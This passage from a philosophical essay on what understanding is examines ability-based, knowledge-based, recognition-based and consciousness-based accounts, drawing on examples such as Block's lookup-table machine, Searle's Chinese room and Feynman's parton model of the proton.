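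A better objection is that understanding seems to explain the ability. It's natural to say that Owen can answer the question about the steeper slope because he understands why the block slides. If his understanding were just his ability to answer such questions, this explanation would be as empty as that of the doctor in Molière's play, who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. So Owen's understanding seems to be something else that gives him the ability, such as seeing how the forces combine.

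Hills could reply that abilities do explain things. If I say that a woman lifted a trunk because she's strong, I rule out that she used a pulley or that the trunk was empty, even though strength is an ability to lift things. Similarly, "Owen answered because he understood" rules out a lucky guess. This is a fair reply about any single answer, but it doesn't explain why Owen has all six abilities together while Ruth has only some of them. Wilkenfeld can say more, because on his account the abilities depend on a representation that Owen has and Ruth lacks. But then the representation provides much of the explanation, and the abilities begin to seem like a way of telling which representations are good.

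Some of these abilities may also be part of understanding while others are only signs of it. A stroke can take away someone's speech but leave their understanding of why the mirror fogs, so being able to explain it in their own words seems to be a sign of understanding and not a part of it. Hills discusses this objection, and Sullivan thinks it is correct. It's much harder to imagine someone who understands why the mirror fogs but couldn't work out, even silently and given plenty of time, that a heated one would stay clear. If any of the six abilities are part of understanding, the strongest candidate is the ability to draw conclusions about similar cases.

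### Knowing how and knowing that

Hills calls the abilities in her account "practical know how", which connects it to an older dispute. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is so. He argued against the idea that people act intelligently by first consulting a fact and then acting on it. Ryle pointed out that a person can also consult facts well or stupidly, for example by picking an irrelevant one. If consulting a fact well meant consulting another fact first, nobody would ever act. So at some point the intelligence has to be in the action itself, just as Carroll's Tortoise at some point has to draw the conclusion.

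Ryle's best-known example is a clown who trips and tumbles on purpose. A clumsy man might make the same movements. The clown's skill is, in words that Bengson quotes, "a factor which could not be separately recorded by a camera". Ryle took this factor to be an ability to do such things in the right way in varying circumstances, not a hidden train of thought running alongside the tumbling.

In *Knowing How* (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is the case. They began with grammar. To know where to buy a newspaper is to know, of some place, that you can buy one there, and to know when to leave is to know, of some time, that it is a time to leave. "Knowing how to" has the same form, so to know how to ride a bicycle should be to know, of some way, that it is a way for you to ride a bicycle.

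The obvious problem is that you can watch a cyclist, correctly think "that is a way for me to ride a bicycle", and still fall off when you try. Stanley and Williamson answer that you know the fact but not under a "practical mode of presentation". You can think of the same thing in more than one way. For example, a man might see someone in a mirror whose trousers are on fire without realising that he is looking at himself, and he'll check his own trousers only when he thinks "*my* trousers are on fire". They hold that a cyclist similarly thinks of the way of riding in a manner tied to doing it.

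They also deny that know-how is an ability. A pianist who loses both arms still knows how to play the piano, but she can't play it. They reply to Ryle's regress that you can know that turning the handle opens the door, and use that knowledge without stopping to consider it.

The weak point is the practical mode of presentation, which seems to be the ability under another name. If the cyclist differs from the spectator only in thinking of the method the way people who can ride do, Ryle's followers will say they have what they wanted. Stanley and Williamson can still insist that what the cyclist knows is a fact.

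Writers on understanding have tended to adopt these positions. Those who think understanding is more than factual knowledge side with Ryle and point to the abilities it involves, while those who think it is only factual knowledge try to show, as Stanley and Williamson do, that knowing facts is enough for those abilities. If Stanley and Williamson are right, Hills can't show that understanding goes beyond knowledge of facts just by showing that it is know-how.

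### Sullivan's argument that ordinary knowledge takes abilities too

Sullivan thinks this detour is unnecessary. She accepts for the sake of argument that someone who understands must have all six abilities Hills lists, but denies that understanding is therefore know-how, because knowing ordinary facts also requires abilities.

She takes this idea from virtue epistemologists, who hold that knowing something means getting it right through your own ability. A beginner at a potter's wheel may make a vase by luck, but a potter could do it again with different clay, even if it had a few air bubbles. In the same way, a lucky guess about the colour of a traffic light isn't knowledge.

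Sullivan then distinguishes the potter's ability from those that give people knowledge. Eyesight works without any intention on your part. A good detective's ability to tell which witnesses to trust takes judgement, though with practice it may become second nature. Both produce true beliefs. Centring clay on a wheel is different because it means handling a physical thing, and no number of instructional videos can guarantee that you'll manage it. She calls this last kind of ability "embodied" and associates it with know-how.

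She tests Hills's list on a variation of Pritchard's fire example. A man comes home to find his house burning, and the fire marshal tells him that old nine-volt batteries sparked and set their box alight. He remembers touching one with his tongue as a child and feeling a jolt, and he sees that he could have prevented the fire by taping over the terminals. He understands why the fire happened, but he then tells his young daughter only that old batteries caught fire, which leaves her in the same position as the boy in Pritchard's example.

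Sullivan argues that following an explanation is just understanding what people say, which the daughter must already do in order to learn about the batteries. Explaining something in your own words is answering a question, and anyone who knows that batteries caused the fire can answer some questions about it. The daughter could even tell a friend that nine-volt batteries are made differently from the ones in the TV remote and sometimes spark. If the friend asked why that makes them spark, she would shrug. (Sullivan prints the shrug as an emoticon.)

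Sullivan compares drawing a conclusion, which looks more like a skill, with the detective's conclusion that a witness is reliable. Both take judgement and result in a belief. She says the same of complicated mathematics. To count to ten you need to know that 2 comes after 1, 3 comes after 2, and so on, and somebody who knows this is unlikely to have trouble working out that 6 comes before 7. A long proof has more steps, but she sees no difference in kind.

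Sullivan treats the remaining cases, the similar ones, as an instance of a requirement on all knowledge, that you could still get the answer right if conditions were slightly different. The father can explain how the batteries ignited a cardboard box, so he can also explain how they would have ignited newspapers. On her view, the second explanation requires no ability beyond the one that gave him the first.

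### What Hills can answer

Sullivan is right that someone can understand why clay must be centred without being able to centre it. But her treatment of similar cases doesn't work for the daughter.

The daughter trusts her father, and he is reliable. If a candle had started the fire, he would have told her, and she would have believed him and been right. So she meets the requirement that Sullivan says applies to all knowledge. But she still can't work out whether the batteries would have set fire to newspapers, because nobody has told her. Sullivan argues that someone who would have drawn the right conclusion in different circumstances must be capable of drawing it now. That's true of the father, who would have worked it out himself, but not of the daughter, who would have been right only because he told her.

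This is the best answer open to Hills. Eyesight or trust in a good witness can give you a fact but leave you unable to do anything further with it. The abilities on Hills's list are those you must have once you have the explanation, however you got it. Sullivan could reply that these are still mental abilities that produce true beliefs, so they are of the same general kind as the detective's.

That's true, and it supports her conclusion that understanding why isn't like throwing pots. But it doesn't support the view that ordinary knowledge of an explanation is enough for understanding, since the daughter has that knowledge and lacks the abilities.

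Hills can also question Sullivan's link between know-how and handling physical objects. Ryle's examples of know-how included playing chess, making jokes and arguing. Someone who plays chess blindfold by calling out the moves still uses her know-how, even though she doesn't touch the pieces. And if knowing how to argue is know-how, then drawing conclusions from reasons seems to be know-how too.

Sullivan allows that grasping might be an attitude distinct from believing, or that it might involve thinking of the same facts in a different way. Hills could adopt either suggestion, but she would then have to say more about grasping than that it gives people the six abilities.

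### Whether you can grasp something at will

Another objection is that grasping is unlike a skill because you can't do it at will. In this respect it is more like seeing with your eyes than like holding something in your hand. Hills says that the abilities in understanding are ones "which you can exercise if you choose". You can choose to pick up a ball, or to make a vase if you're a potter, but you can't choose to see why the mirror fogs. You can concentrate or ask someone to explain it again, but you can't decide whether you will then see it, or stop seeing it once you have.

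The objection counts against the comparison with the ball. It's less damaging to the account, because you can rarely control when you acquire an ability. Children can't choose when they learn to balance on a bicycle, but afterwards they can ride when they like. Hills can say that you acquire the abilities in the flash of insight and can then use them as you choose.

Skills aren't always exercised voluntarily, either. Reading takes years of practice, but a fluent reader who looks at a word can't help reading it. In an experiment that John Ridley Stroop published in 1935, people took longer to name the colour of a word's ink when the word named a different colour. So grasping could be involuntary and still be the exercise of a skill, although Hills would have to drop the phrase "if you choose" from her description of some abilities.

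### Pitchers, carpenters and a scholar of ballet

So far the question has been whether understanding why is like a practical skill. Bengson asks whether practical skill is itself a kind of understanding, and whether the same thing makes both practical skill and understanding why count as understanding.

Bengson starts with features that all understanding seems to have: it makes sense of something, is more than a feeling, differs from rote memory, is coherent and orderly, comes in degrees, and deserves praise. Scientists' understanding of their theories has these features, and Bengson argues that a skilled performer's understanding has them too. A beginner and a master may both know how to play the piano, but the beginner is clumsy and his grasp soon reaches its limits. Bengson borrows a contrast from the philosopher John Campbell between someone with "phrasebook" knowledge of a tool, who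 can make the standard moves with it, and someone who can adapt its use to new materials and jobs. Hills draws much the same contrast when she requires people to handle similar cases, but her cases call for a conclusion or an explanation rather than a change in how someone uses a tool.

Bengson distinguishes practical from theoretical understanding by what each equips you to do. Practical understanding guides intelligent action, and theoretical understanding helps you answer questions about why, what or how. A person can have either without the other. For example, a scholar who can't move might know all about the anatomy and history of ballet, while a fine dancer may know none of it.

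Bengson's examples make it hard to believe that practical understanding consists in standing in some suitable relation to an explanation, which is how many philosophers account for understanding in general. The baseball pitcher Phil Niekro could presumably throw his famous knuckleball, a pitch that flutters unpredictably, without knowing why it flutters. Expert batters hit fast balls by repeatedly moving their gaze ahead to where they expect the ball to go, and research has found that they are unaware of doing this. Many carpenters sand wood with a stroke that cuts the fibres instead of breaking them, but don't know that this is why the surface comes out smooth.

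These examples don't refute Hills, because she is writing only about understanding why, and Niekro may not have understood why his pitch fluttered. But they do count against using her list of abilities to explain understanding in general, since most of those abilities involve explanations. The ballet scholar is also a counterexample to the claim that all understanding is practical ability.

Bengson concludes that both kinds of understanding must rest on something else, a single type of state that makes each of them a case of understanding. His theory is based on how a person conceives of the thing they understand. He allows that someone can have one kind without the other, as the scholar and the dancer show, and his claim goes beyond saying that it's better to have both, as a player who becomes a coach might.

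The shared features don't establish that the pitcher and the physicist have the same kind of understanding. Bengson himself compares the opposing view to the case of jade, a single name for two minerals, nephrite and jadeite, that are both hard, often green and good for carving. The answer depends largely on whether skilled performers conceive of what they are doing in the way his theory requires. Hubert Dreyfus, whom Bengson quotes, thought that skills are stored as dispositions to respond to situations and not as representations in the mind. If that is true of Niekro's pitching, he and the physicist may have less in common than the word "understand" suggests. Wilkenfeld would face the same problem if he wanted to count the pitcher's skill as understanding.

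### Which disagreements are about words

A simple test of whether a dispute is verbal is to ban the disputed word and see whether any disagreement remains.

Much of the disagreement between Hills and Sullivan is about the word "know-how". They agree that someone who understands can draw conclusions and explain similar cases, and that these are things people do in their heads. Sullivan reserves the word for practical tasks, while Hills also uses it for these mental ones. They would still have to settle whether anyone who knows an explanation in the ordinary way already has these abilities. The example of the daughter is a good reason to think that such knowledge doesn't guarantee them.

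Whether the daughter understands at all is also largely a question of how to use the word "understand". Sullivan reports that Paulina Sliwa, who thinks understanding is knowledge, says the girl does understand, but only a little. Hills would say she doesn't. Sliwa and Hills could still agree about everything the girl knows and can do. *Towards Ideal Understanding* (Hubert and Malfatti, 2023) points out that understanding can come in degrees and still have a minimum threshold. Sliwa puts the threshold lower than Hills does, and Wilkenfeld lets it vary with context.

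Whether understanding has to be accurate is more than a question about words. Everyone can agree that the sailor's picture of the sky is useful and false, but people who want to understand the stars still have to decide whether they should be satisfied with it. Bengson's question about the pitcher and the physicist is substantive too, because it concerns what is going on in them rather than what to call it.

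The most important disagreement is about whether someone can have either the abilities or the insight without the other. Hills thinks that knowing the explanation doesn't guarantee being able to use it. If she is right, the knowledge account has to require more than ordinary knowledge. Strevens objects that someone could have every ability on her list and still not grasp why the result holds.

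## Skill without insight in imagined cases

A herd of a hundred deer has ten stags and ninety hinds. Biologists who want to know how fast the herd will lose genetic variety by chance, which they call drift, often start from a model in which any animal is equally likely to mate with any other. In that model a population of size *N* loses a fraction 1/(2*N*) of its genetic variety each generation, so the herd should lose 0.5%. But half of every fawn's genes come from a stag, and there are only ten of those, so the real herd drifts faster. Instead of giving up the model, biologists put a smaller number into it, the "effective population". For *M* males and *F* females, a standard formula is

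*N* = 4*MF* / (*M* + *F*),

which gives 36 for the deer and a loss of about 1.4% per generation.

Strevens imagines a student who has learned formulas like this one by rote, along with the conditions for using each. She gets any straightforward question right, but she has no idea why she should use a number other than the real one, or why this formula and not another. Her explanation of the drift is correct, and she knows this because a good teacher gave it to her. Strevens thinks her understanding is still limited, and that memorising a definition of "effective population" wouldn't improve it unless she could use the definition.

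But she lacks some of the abilities on Hills's list. Suppose that the herd numbers 1,000 in one generation, 10 in the next and 1,000 again in the third. The effective population over the three generations is about 29, which comes from a different formula. Even if she knows that formula too, she has to be taught how to handle a herd that has both few stags and a bad winter. A student who knows that the effective population is the size of a randomly mating population that would drift equally fast can start working it out herself.

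Whenever somebody performs well without seeming to understand, ability theorists can reply that the rote performer will fail on a wider range of questions. In this case Strevens more or less agrees, because he thinks the student lacks a wider ability of a particular kind.

### Grasp as recognition

On Strevens's theory, to grasp a property is to be able to recognise its instances. Dog owners can recognise dogs and understand an explanation of why dogs have such a good sense of smell, although hardly any of them could say what makes an animal a dog. Recognition doesn't have to involve the senses, so you can also recognise that 41 is a prime number or that there is a black hole at the centre of the galaxy.

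A person's grasp can vary in accuracy and scope. With the concept of a dog, for example, accuracy is how reliably you can tell dogs from other things, and scope is how wide a variety of dogs you can do it for. Speed doesn't count, so practising long division makes you faster without giving you a better grasp of division. You also need only one method that would work in some circumstances. Strevens might not be able to spot a forged painting in a gallery, but he could recognise any forgery by watching the forger paint it, so he grasps what a forgery is. The biology student is accurate within her range, but her scope is poor because her formulas leave out endlessly many populations.

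You also have to be able to recognise things without help. Someone who picks out trilobites by reading museum labels doesn't meet this condition. Strevens uses it to deal with a difficult historical case. After the Second World War, particle accelerators produced far more photographs than physicists could inspect, so the physicists hired "scanners", most of whom had no background in physics, to look for the patterns that different particles make. A talented scanner could reliably pick out protons with very little idea of what a proton is. Strevens answers that scanners can recognise protons only in photographs that other people have prepared for them. Having been taught which patterns to look for doesn't disqualify them in his view, since most people are also taught to recognise dogs.

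This answer seems to depend on how the laboratory happened to divide the work. Suppose the physicists also give a scanner a checklist for running the equipment, and she learns to produce the photographs herself. She no longer needs anyone's help, but she knows no more than before about what protons are.

Another example leads Strevens to change the theory. In it, mathematicians define a "thrime" as a prime number between 15 and 30. Someone hears only that "thrime" names some mathematical property and that the numbers that have it are 17, 19, 23 and 29. She can identify every thrime with perfect accuracy and without help, yet she hardly grasps what a thrime is.

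He thinks the trouble is that the word "thrime" lets her think about the property and the list lets her recognise its instances, but the two are almost unrelated. The word alone would never lead her to 17, and infinitely many other properties fit the same list. So in the final version of the theory, a person grasps a property to the extent that whatever enables them to think about it *also* enables them to recognise it. A definition enables both, and so does a dog owner's familiarity with how dogs look and behave. The person scanning with the checklist now doesn't count as grasping what a proton is, as she should not, because she thinks about protons using a word borrowed from physicists but recognises them using the checklist.

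This change is bigger than it looks, because the person with the list and the person with the definition classify exactly the same numbers as thrimes. The final theory therefore depends on how someone recognises things as well as how well they do it.

An ability theorist could avoid this by widening the questions again. If the mathematicians move the upper limit from 30 to 40, the person with the definition will add 31 and 37, and the person with the list won't know what to do. But Strevens can't rely on tests of what people do with a property after detecting it, because he holds that grasp concerns only detection. His example is a child who is good at arithmetic and has just learned what a prime number is. She can check whether a number is prime, but she can't prove anything about primes or use them to explain anything. He thinks she still grasps the property firmly, and that any further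 understanding of primes goes beyond grasp. Detection and use are harder to separate for a property like electric charge. A physicist may infer that a glass rod is charged from the fact that she rubbed it with silk, or that it gives off sparks, and to do this she needs the same theory she would use to explain things with charge.

An explanation also contains relations as well as properties. In the deer case, the fast drift depends on the small number of stags. Strevens leaves the grasp of explanatory relations, such as causation, for later work, but he expects grasping a causal structure to be an ability to recognise it. A logic student, though, could reliably recognise valid arguments by comparing them with a memorised list of valid forms, and never see why any conclusion follows. Strevens could say that she lacks the same sort of thing as the person with the list of thrimes, but he would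 then have to explain what she lacks, and the inferential and ability accounts disagree about that.

### Counting what-if questions

If the way to deal with the rote performer is to ask more questions, it matters which questions we ask. Petri Ylikoski and Jaakko Kuorikoski hold that people understand something to the extent that they can correctly say what would have happened if things had been different. Siegel objects in *Scientific Understanding as Narrative Intelligibility* that two explanations can support the same number of these answers even though only one gives any understanding.

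Siegel borrows an example from the philosopher David Lewis, in which Lewis writes somebody a letter of recommendation. One listener hears that the letter got the candidate a job at Cornell, that the candidate met their partner there, and that the couple had children, who later had children. Another hears that the letter caused the candidate's grandchildren to exist, that Lewis wrote it because the candidate's dissertation impressed him, that it went to Cornell by post, and that an admirer of Lewis was on the hiring committee. The second listener can say that there would be no grandchildren if somebody had stolen and shredded the letter, but may have no idea how a letter leads to grandchildren. Siegel concludes that understanding also requires a person to think of the events as bearing on the outcome, in the way that events in a story bear on its ending.

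The ability theorist can reply that the listeners can answer equally many questions, but not the same ones. Only the first can say what would have happened if the candidate had gone to Cornell and stayed single. This is a good reply to an argument based on the number of questions each can answer, but someone must then decide which questions matter. The obvious choices are questions about how the letter led to the grandchildren, which a person can answer only if they know the steps in between.

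### A machine that looks up its answers

The biology student, the scanner and the person with the list all fail on something, but Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine that never fails. The paper is about intelligence, meaning the ability to think or reason at all. Block argues against the idea that anything that can reply sensibly to whatever you might say to it is intelligent. That idea grew out of Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which.

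People can type only a finite number of strings of sentences in an hour. Block imagines a very large team of programmers listing all the strings that read as a conversation in which one side makes sense, and storing them in a machine. To keep that side consistent, the team might write whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When you type a sentence, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When you reply, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and prints the fourth. It can go on like this for an hour and make sense the whole time. But Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and stored it.

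Nobody could build this machine. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation uses a hundred of them. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*.

This becomes a test of understanding if the programmers store the replies of a patient physicist instead of Aunt Bertha's. Asked why bathroom mirrors fog up, the machine will explain it in several different ways and handle any similar case you bring up. Asking a wider range of questions won't turn up one it can't answer, since we have stipulated that the table covers all of them.

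Defenders of the skill view could object that the machine runs out of replies after an hour, whereas a physicist could carry on. Block answers that the programmers could make the table longer, and that a physicist's replies also end, at her death. Defenders could reply that a physicist would carry on if it weren't for death, boredom and limited memory. But that reply appeals to the mechanisms in her head that would keep going, and no longer just to how well she performs.

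A better reply is that the machine doesn't have the abilities. Hills's list includes drawing conclusions, but the machine only finds the next line without concluding anything. She also requires a correct belief, and it's hard to see how a table of sentences could believe anything. Wilkenfeld can say that the machine has no representation of the mirror to change. Both can therefore deny that the machine understands, which is surely right.

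They can do this only because their accounts don't depend entirely on performance. If a physicist and the table would give the same answers to every question, and only the physicist understands, then the difference must lie in how they arrive at the answers. Block draws the same conclusion about intelligence. An ability account can deny that the table understands, but only if the ability requires reaching the answer in the right way, for example by working it out from the explanation. That requirement brings it close to the inferential account.

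Block doesn't claim to know what the right way is. He says that the machine's processing lacks the necessary "richness" and wishes he could say more. He does reject the explanation that the machine is stupid because its cleverness belongs to other people. He accepts that some performances borrow their cleverness, as when a man called Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both by copying each one's moves against the other. But if a table identical to the machine's came together by cosmic accident, there would be no clever programmers behind it, and the machine would still be no more intelligent.

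No human could memorise such a table, even for fog alone. So when a student correctly answers a wide range of unfamiliar questions, her teacher can safely conclude that she is working the answers out. Whether a neural network's good answers support the same conclusion equally well depends on how much the network's workings resemble a table of its answers.

### The Chinese room

In a better-known example, from *Minds, brains, and programs*, John Searle (1980) imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a book of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to send out in response to the ones that come in, and his replies are so good that people outside think they are corresponding with a native speaker. Searle says that the man doesn't understand a word of Chinese, even though he has everything a computer has when it runs a program. He concludes that running a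 program can't be enough for understanding.

A common reply is that the man is only part of a larger system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors and still not understand Chinese.

Block also says that a person could memorise replies in Chinese without understanding them, but he objects only to a machine that does nothing but look things up. In a note he says that some systems in which a person shuffles symbols *would* be intelligent, depending on whether the causal relations among their states mirror the relations among our own mental states. His machine is the better test of the ability accounts because we know exactly how it gets its answers, whereas Searle's rulebook might either contain only stored replies or include a long procedure for working out what happens when damp air meets warm glass.

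### Grasping as conscious experience

In *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, Bourget (2015) thinks that the difference between believing something and grasping it is a difference in conscious experience. For example, Jane has smoked for fifteen years and knows all about the dangers. When a colleague who smokes gets lung cancer, she learns nothing new about the risks, but they finally sink in and she quits. On Bourget's theory, to grasp something at a given moment is to have a conscious experience with that thing as its content. A sleeping person can still grasp it in the sense that she is disposed to have such experiences. These experiences are different from the feeling of understanding.

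Bourget argues against a family of views he calls inferential, which is broad enough to include the ability accounts. Someone who can't see colours might learn so much about them that she could draw more conclusions about red things than most people can, and she still wouldn't grasp what red is. Bourget knows that the volume of the Sun is about 1.412 × 10¹⁸ cubic kilometres. He can infer, for example, that the Sun is bigger than his house, but he doesn't think he really grasps how big it is. Nothing that passes through his mind would be different if the exponent were 19.

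He also argues that inferential views give no way to measure how much a person grasps. Any fact has infinitely many consequences, but a finite brain can draw only finitely many. If grasp is the proportion a person can draw, then everyone's grasp of everything is zero. This is a problem only for views that count all the consequences, so it doesn't affect Hills, who requires a short list of particular abilities.

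The colour and Sun examples are about grasping a single fact, which is different from understanding why something is so. Bourget quotes Knut Nordby, who saw no colours and wrote that no amount of theory could help him understand their true nature. But Nordby thoroughly understood the physics of colour and how the eye's receptors work, so he could presumably have explained why a ripe tomato looks red to other people much better than most people who can see red. Similarly, an astronomer can understand why the Sun shines without being able to picture its size.

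Bourget gives another example that is closer to understanding why. You have been through every step of a proof, and someone you trust has told you that the conclusion follows, but you don't see how. After going through it several more times, you do. On his theory you see it almost literally, because you are now conscious of the relation between the premises and the conclusion. McSweeney, in *Why Mary Left Her Room*, accepts his arguments and adds that grasping consists in matching what you experience with what you are thinking about.

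But your abilities also change the moment you see how the proof works. You can now reconstruct a line you have forgotten or tell which premise you could do without. Bourget says the abilities of the people in his examples hardly change, but that isn't plausible in the proof case. In a later chapter, *A Phenomenal Theory of Grasping and Understanding*, he accepts that a student who finally grasps a tricky philosophical claim also becomes able to tell that it is true.

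But he can explain why the two go together. He thinks consciousness drives reasoning, so becoming conscious of a connection makes you better at reasoning with it. This lets him say that Jane quit *because* she grasped the danger, and the explanation isn't empty like the one Molière's doctor gives for why opium causes sleep.

### A system with no experience

If Bourget is right and Block's machine has no experiences, it can't grasp anything. Most people want that verdict, but the reason for it has nothing to do with looking up answers. Suppose engineers replace the table with a program that works out what will happen to the mirror from a detailed model of damp air and cold glass. The machine now does something very like what the physicist does, and Wilkenfeld might well say that it understands. On Bourget's view, it still grasps nothing unless it is also conscious.

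Bourget wouldn't want to base his argument on either machine. In the later chapter he says that judgments about far-fetched examples only reveal our concept of grasping, and that he wants to know what real cases of grasping have in common. This is a sensible way to study people. Conscious experience might be what the real cases have in common, but his cases all involve humans, which makes the result hard to extend to machines.

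We also can't check whether an AI system meets his condition. *AI and Consciousness* argues that nobody, including the experts, knows whether AI systems could soon be conscious. If grasping requires experience, nobody knows whether these systems could grasp anything, and even a complete account of how they produce their answers wouldn't settle the question without a theory of consciousness.

The condition is hard to check in people too. Owen and Ruth are both conscious, so Bourget would have to say that Owen has an experience of how the forces on the block combine and that Ruth doesn't. We can't find out by asking them, because Bourget thinks people fail to notice most of the experiences involved in thinking. The best evidence that Owen has the experience is that he can say what happens when the slope gets steeper.

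## What the practice of physics and mathematics shows

Arguments about imagined students can go unresolved, so some philosophers look at working scientists instead. De Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, wanted an account that fits both present science and its history. This is hard because scientists have disagreed about what understanding requires. De Regt, Leonelli and Eigner, in *Focusing on Scientific Understanding*, give examples from physics. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin's test for understanding something was whether you could make a mechanical model of it. In the 1920s, Erwin Schrödinger objected to matrix mechanics, an early version of quantum theory, because nobody could picture what it described. Werner Heisenberg, whose theory it was, thought physicists could understand the atom without picturing it.

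De Regt and Dieks don't take sides. On their view scientists must be able to use a theory before they can understand anything with it, and what makes a theory usable depends partly on the scientists. De Regt's 2017 book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, puts this into two criteria:

1. Scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the observations and is internally consistent.
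2. A theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences, in qualitative terms, without exact calculation.

The second is one test of intelligibility, and de Regt allows that there may be others. Intelligibility is the value scientists give to whatever qualities make a theory easy for them to use. Scientists need intelligible theories, he argues, because a theory doesn't specify how to apply it. They have to decide what to leave out of a model and which approximations are good enough, and that takes a feel for what the theory implies.

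### A sealed can near a fire

Suppose someone leaves a sealed steel can of air next to a fire. According to the kinetic theory, air consists of moving molecules, and its pressure comes from their collisions with the walls. Heat makes the molecules move faster. The University of Calgary's *Pressure and Temperature* gives the usual explanation that they then hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure rises. A physicist can see this without putting in any numbers. She can also see that pumping out half the air first would lower the pressure, and that a loose lid would fly off.

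A calculation tells her how much the pressure rises. The push from each collision is proportional to a molecule's speed, and so is the number of collisions per second, so the pressure grows with the square of the speed. For *N* molecules of mass *m* in a volume *V*, it is

*p* = *Nm*⟨*v*²⟩ / 3*V*,

where ⟨*v*²⟩ is the average of the squared speeds. That average is proportional to the absolute temperature, which starts from −273 °C. Heating the can from 20 °C to 313 °C takes it from 293 to 586 kelvins, so the pressure doubles.

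But a technician who has never heard of molecules might know only the gas law, according to which the pressure in a closed container is proportional to the absolute temperature. She can also tell without calculating that the pressure will rise when the gas is heated, so the gas law is intelligible to her by the second criterion. If she doesn't understand why the pressure rises, she must fail the first criterion, which requires an explanation, because the law doesn't provide one. But de Regt accepts several kinds of explanation, including derivations from laws, so he can't easily say that she lacks one. His criteria, like Newman's inferences in the flagpole case, still leave us needing to say which links between facts explain and which only predict.

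Another objection is that the second criterion is too narrow. De Jong and De Haro (2025), in *Technological Understanding*, report Mieke Boon's suggestion that intelligibility is better defined as the ability to reason with a theory to solve relevant problems. An engineer who works out how thick the can's walls must be uses the kinetic theory, but she needs exact calculation to do so. De Regt can accept most of this, since he offers his test as sufficient but not necessary.

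### An oracle that only predicts

Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every particle experiment and the products of every chemical reaction. It would transform science and technology, but they think scientists would also want to "develop a feeling for the consequences in concrete situations", a phrase they take from de Regt and Dieks.

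Suppose you type a temperature into the oracle and it prints the pressure in a can of gas. You have no idea what it will print, and you wouldn't notice if the answer were absurd. The physicist knows roughly what pressure to expect before she calculates anything.

Krenn and colleagues give the more practical example of a computer that finds the best material yet for storing energy. The discovery might revolutionise batteries, but it wouldn't give chemists any understanding unless they could use the principles behind it in other cases without the computer. In 2022 they counted AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as an oracle of this sort, but allowed that it might later help people understand proteins.

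The oracle is somewhat like Block's machine, which looks up its half of a conversation, but here the question is whether the person consulting it understands. The contrast is also less sharp than it looks. *Scientific understanding* (De Regt, 2015) describes understanding as the ability to use a theory to generate predictions of a system's behaviour. Someone with an oracle can get predictions at any time. She can't produce them herself, but many physicists can't do their calculations without a computer either. They can, however, guess roughly what the result will be, and they become suspicious when the computer gives a different one.

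A patient user of the oracle might learn to foresee the result too. After asking about a thousand cans, she could notice that the pressure always rises in proportion to the absolute temperature, and no longer need to ask. Like the technician, she would then know what will happen but not why. De Regt and Dieks are right that scientists want to be able to foresee consequences, but the oracle's user could do that and still want an explanation.

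### Bjorken's scaling and Feynman's partons

In the late 1960s physicists at Stanford fired electrons at protons and measured how they scattered. Two quantities describe what happens to an electron in such a collision: the energy it loses, written ν, and *Q*², which measures how hard a knock it gets. A harder knock reveals finer detail inside the proton. You'd expect the pattern of scattering to depend on both quantities. James Bjorken worked out from some very abstract mathematics that when both are large, a suitable measure of the scattering depends only on the ratio

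*x* = *Q*² / 2*M*ν,

where *M* is the mass of the proton, in units that make the speed of light 1. If you double both ν and *Q*², nothing changes. Physicists called this "scaling". The experiments agreed with it fairly well, but most physicists couldn't see why it should be true.

Richard Feynman supplied a picture. Think of the proton as a bag of tiny particles, which he called partons, rushing towards the electron at nearly the speed of light. Relativity slows down everything that happens inside the bag, so during the collision the partons hardly have time to affect one another, and the electron bounces off just one of them as if the others weren't there. Let that parton carry a fraction *x* of the proton's momentum *P*, and let *q* be the momentum the electron gives it. The parton has the same mass after the collision as before, so

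(*xP* + *q*)² = (*xP*)².

Multiplying this out gives 2*x*(*P*·*q*) = −*q*². Since *P*·*q* is *M*ν and −*q*² is *Q*², the fraction *x* is *Q*²/2*M*ν, which is Bjorken's ratio. So the ratio is the share of the momentum that the struck parton had, and the scattering pattern shows how the momentum is distributed among the partons. A harder collision doesn't change this distribution because the partons behave like points and have no finer detail to reveal.

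Khalifa uses this episode in his 2017 book to support an account of understanding that comes in degrees. He had earlier given three conditions for understanding, all of them about knowing facts. In the book, he says you understand a result better if you grasp more of the facts and links that explain it, or if your grasp is more like scientific knowledge, which people get by comparing rival explanations. He thinks Bjorken's explanation fell short on both counts, because it left out what was going on inside the proton and there wasn't enough evidence for it. Feynman's partons, which physicists later identified with quarks, corrected the first fault. Physicists resolved the second when they compared the parton model with its rivals, such as J. J. Sakurai's "vector meson dominance" model, and found that the parton model did better.

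On de Regt's theory, the change was that physicists could now use the explanation. Bjorken's version was purely mathematical, but anyone who could imagine an electron bouncing off a small hard particle could reason roughly about Feynman's. Khalifa agrees that the episode fits this theory, but he thinks the pictures mattered only because they helped physicists test hypotheses. In a review of Khalifa's book, de Regt and Anna Höhl reply that this does little justice to physicists like Emmanuel Paschos, who exclaimed that "nobody seems to understand what this scaling means".

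Paschos's complaint supports de Regt less than they suggest. He wasn't asking for more experiments, so something besides the lack of evidence must have bothered him. But he also didn't know that the proton has small hard parts, and this missing fact is the first of the two faults that Khalifa finds in Bjorken's explanation. De Regt could answer that the fact would have been no use to a physicist who couldn't reason with it, and that seems true as well. Feynman's model introduced a new fact, a way of picturing it and a set of new tests, so we can't tell from the episode which of them produced the understanding.

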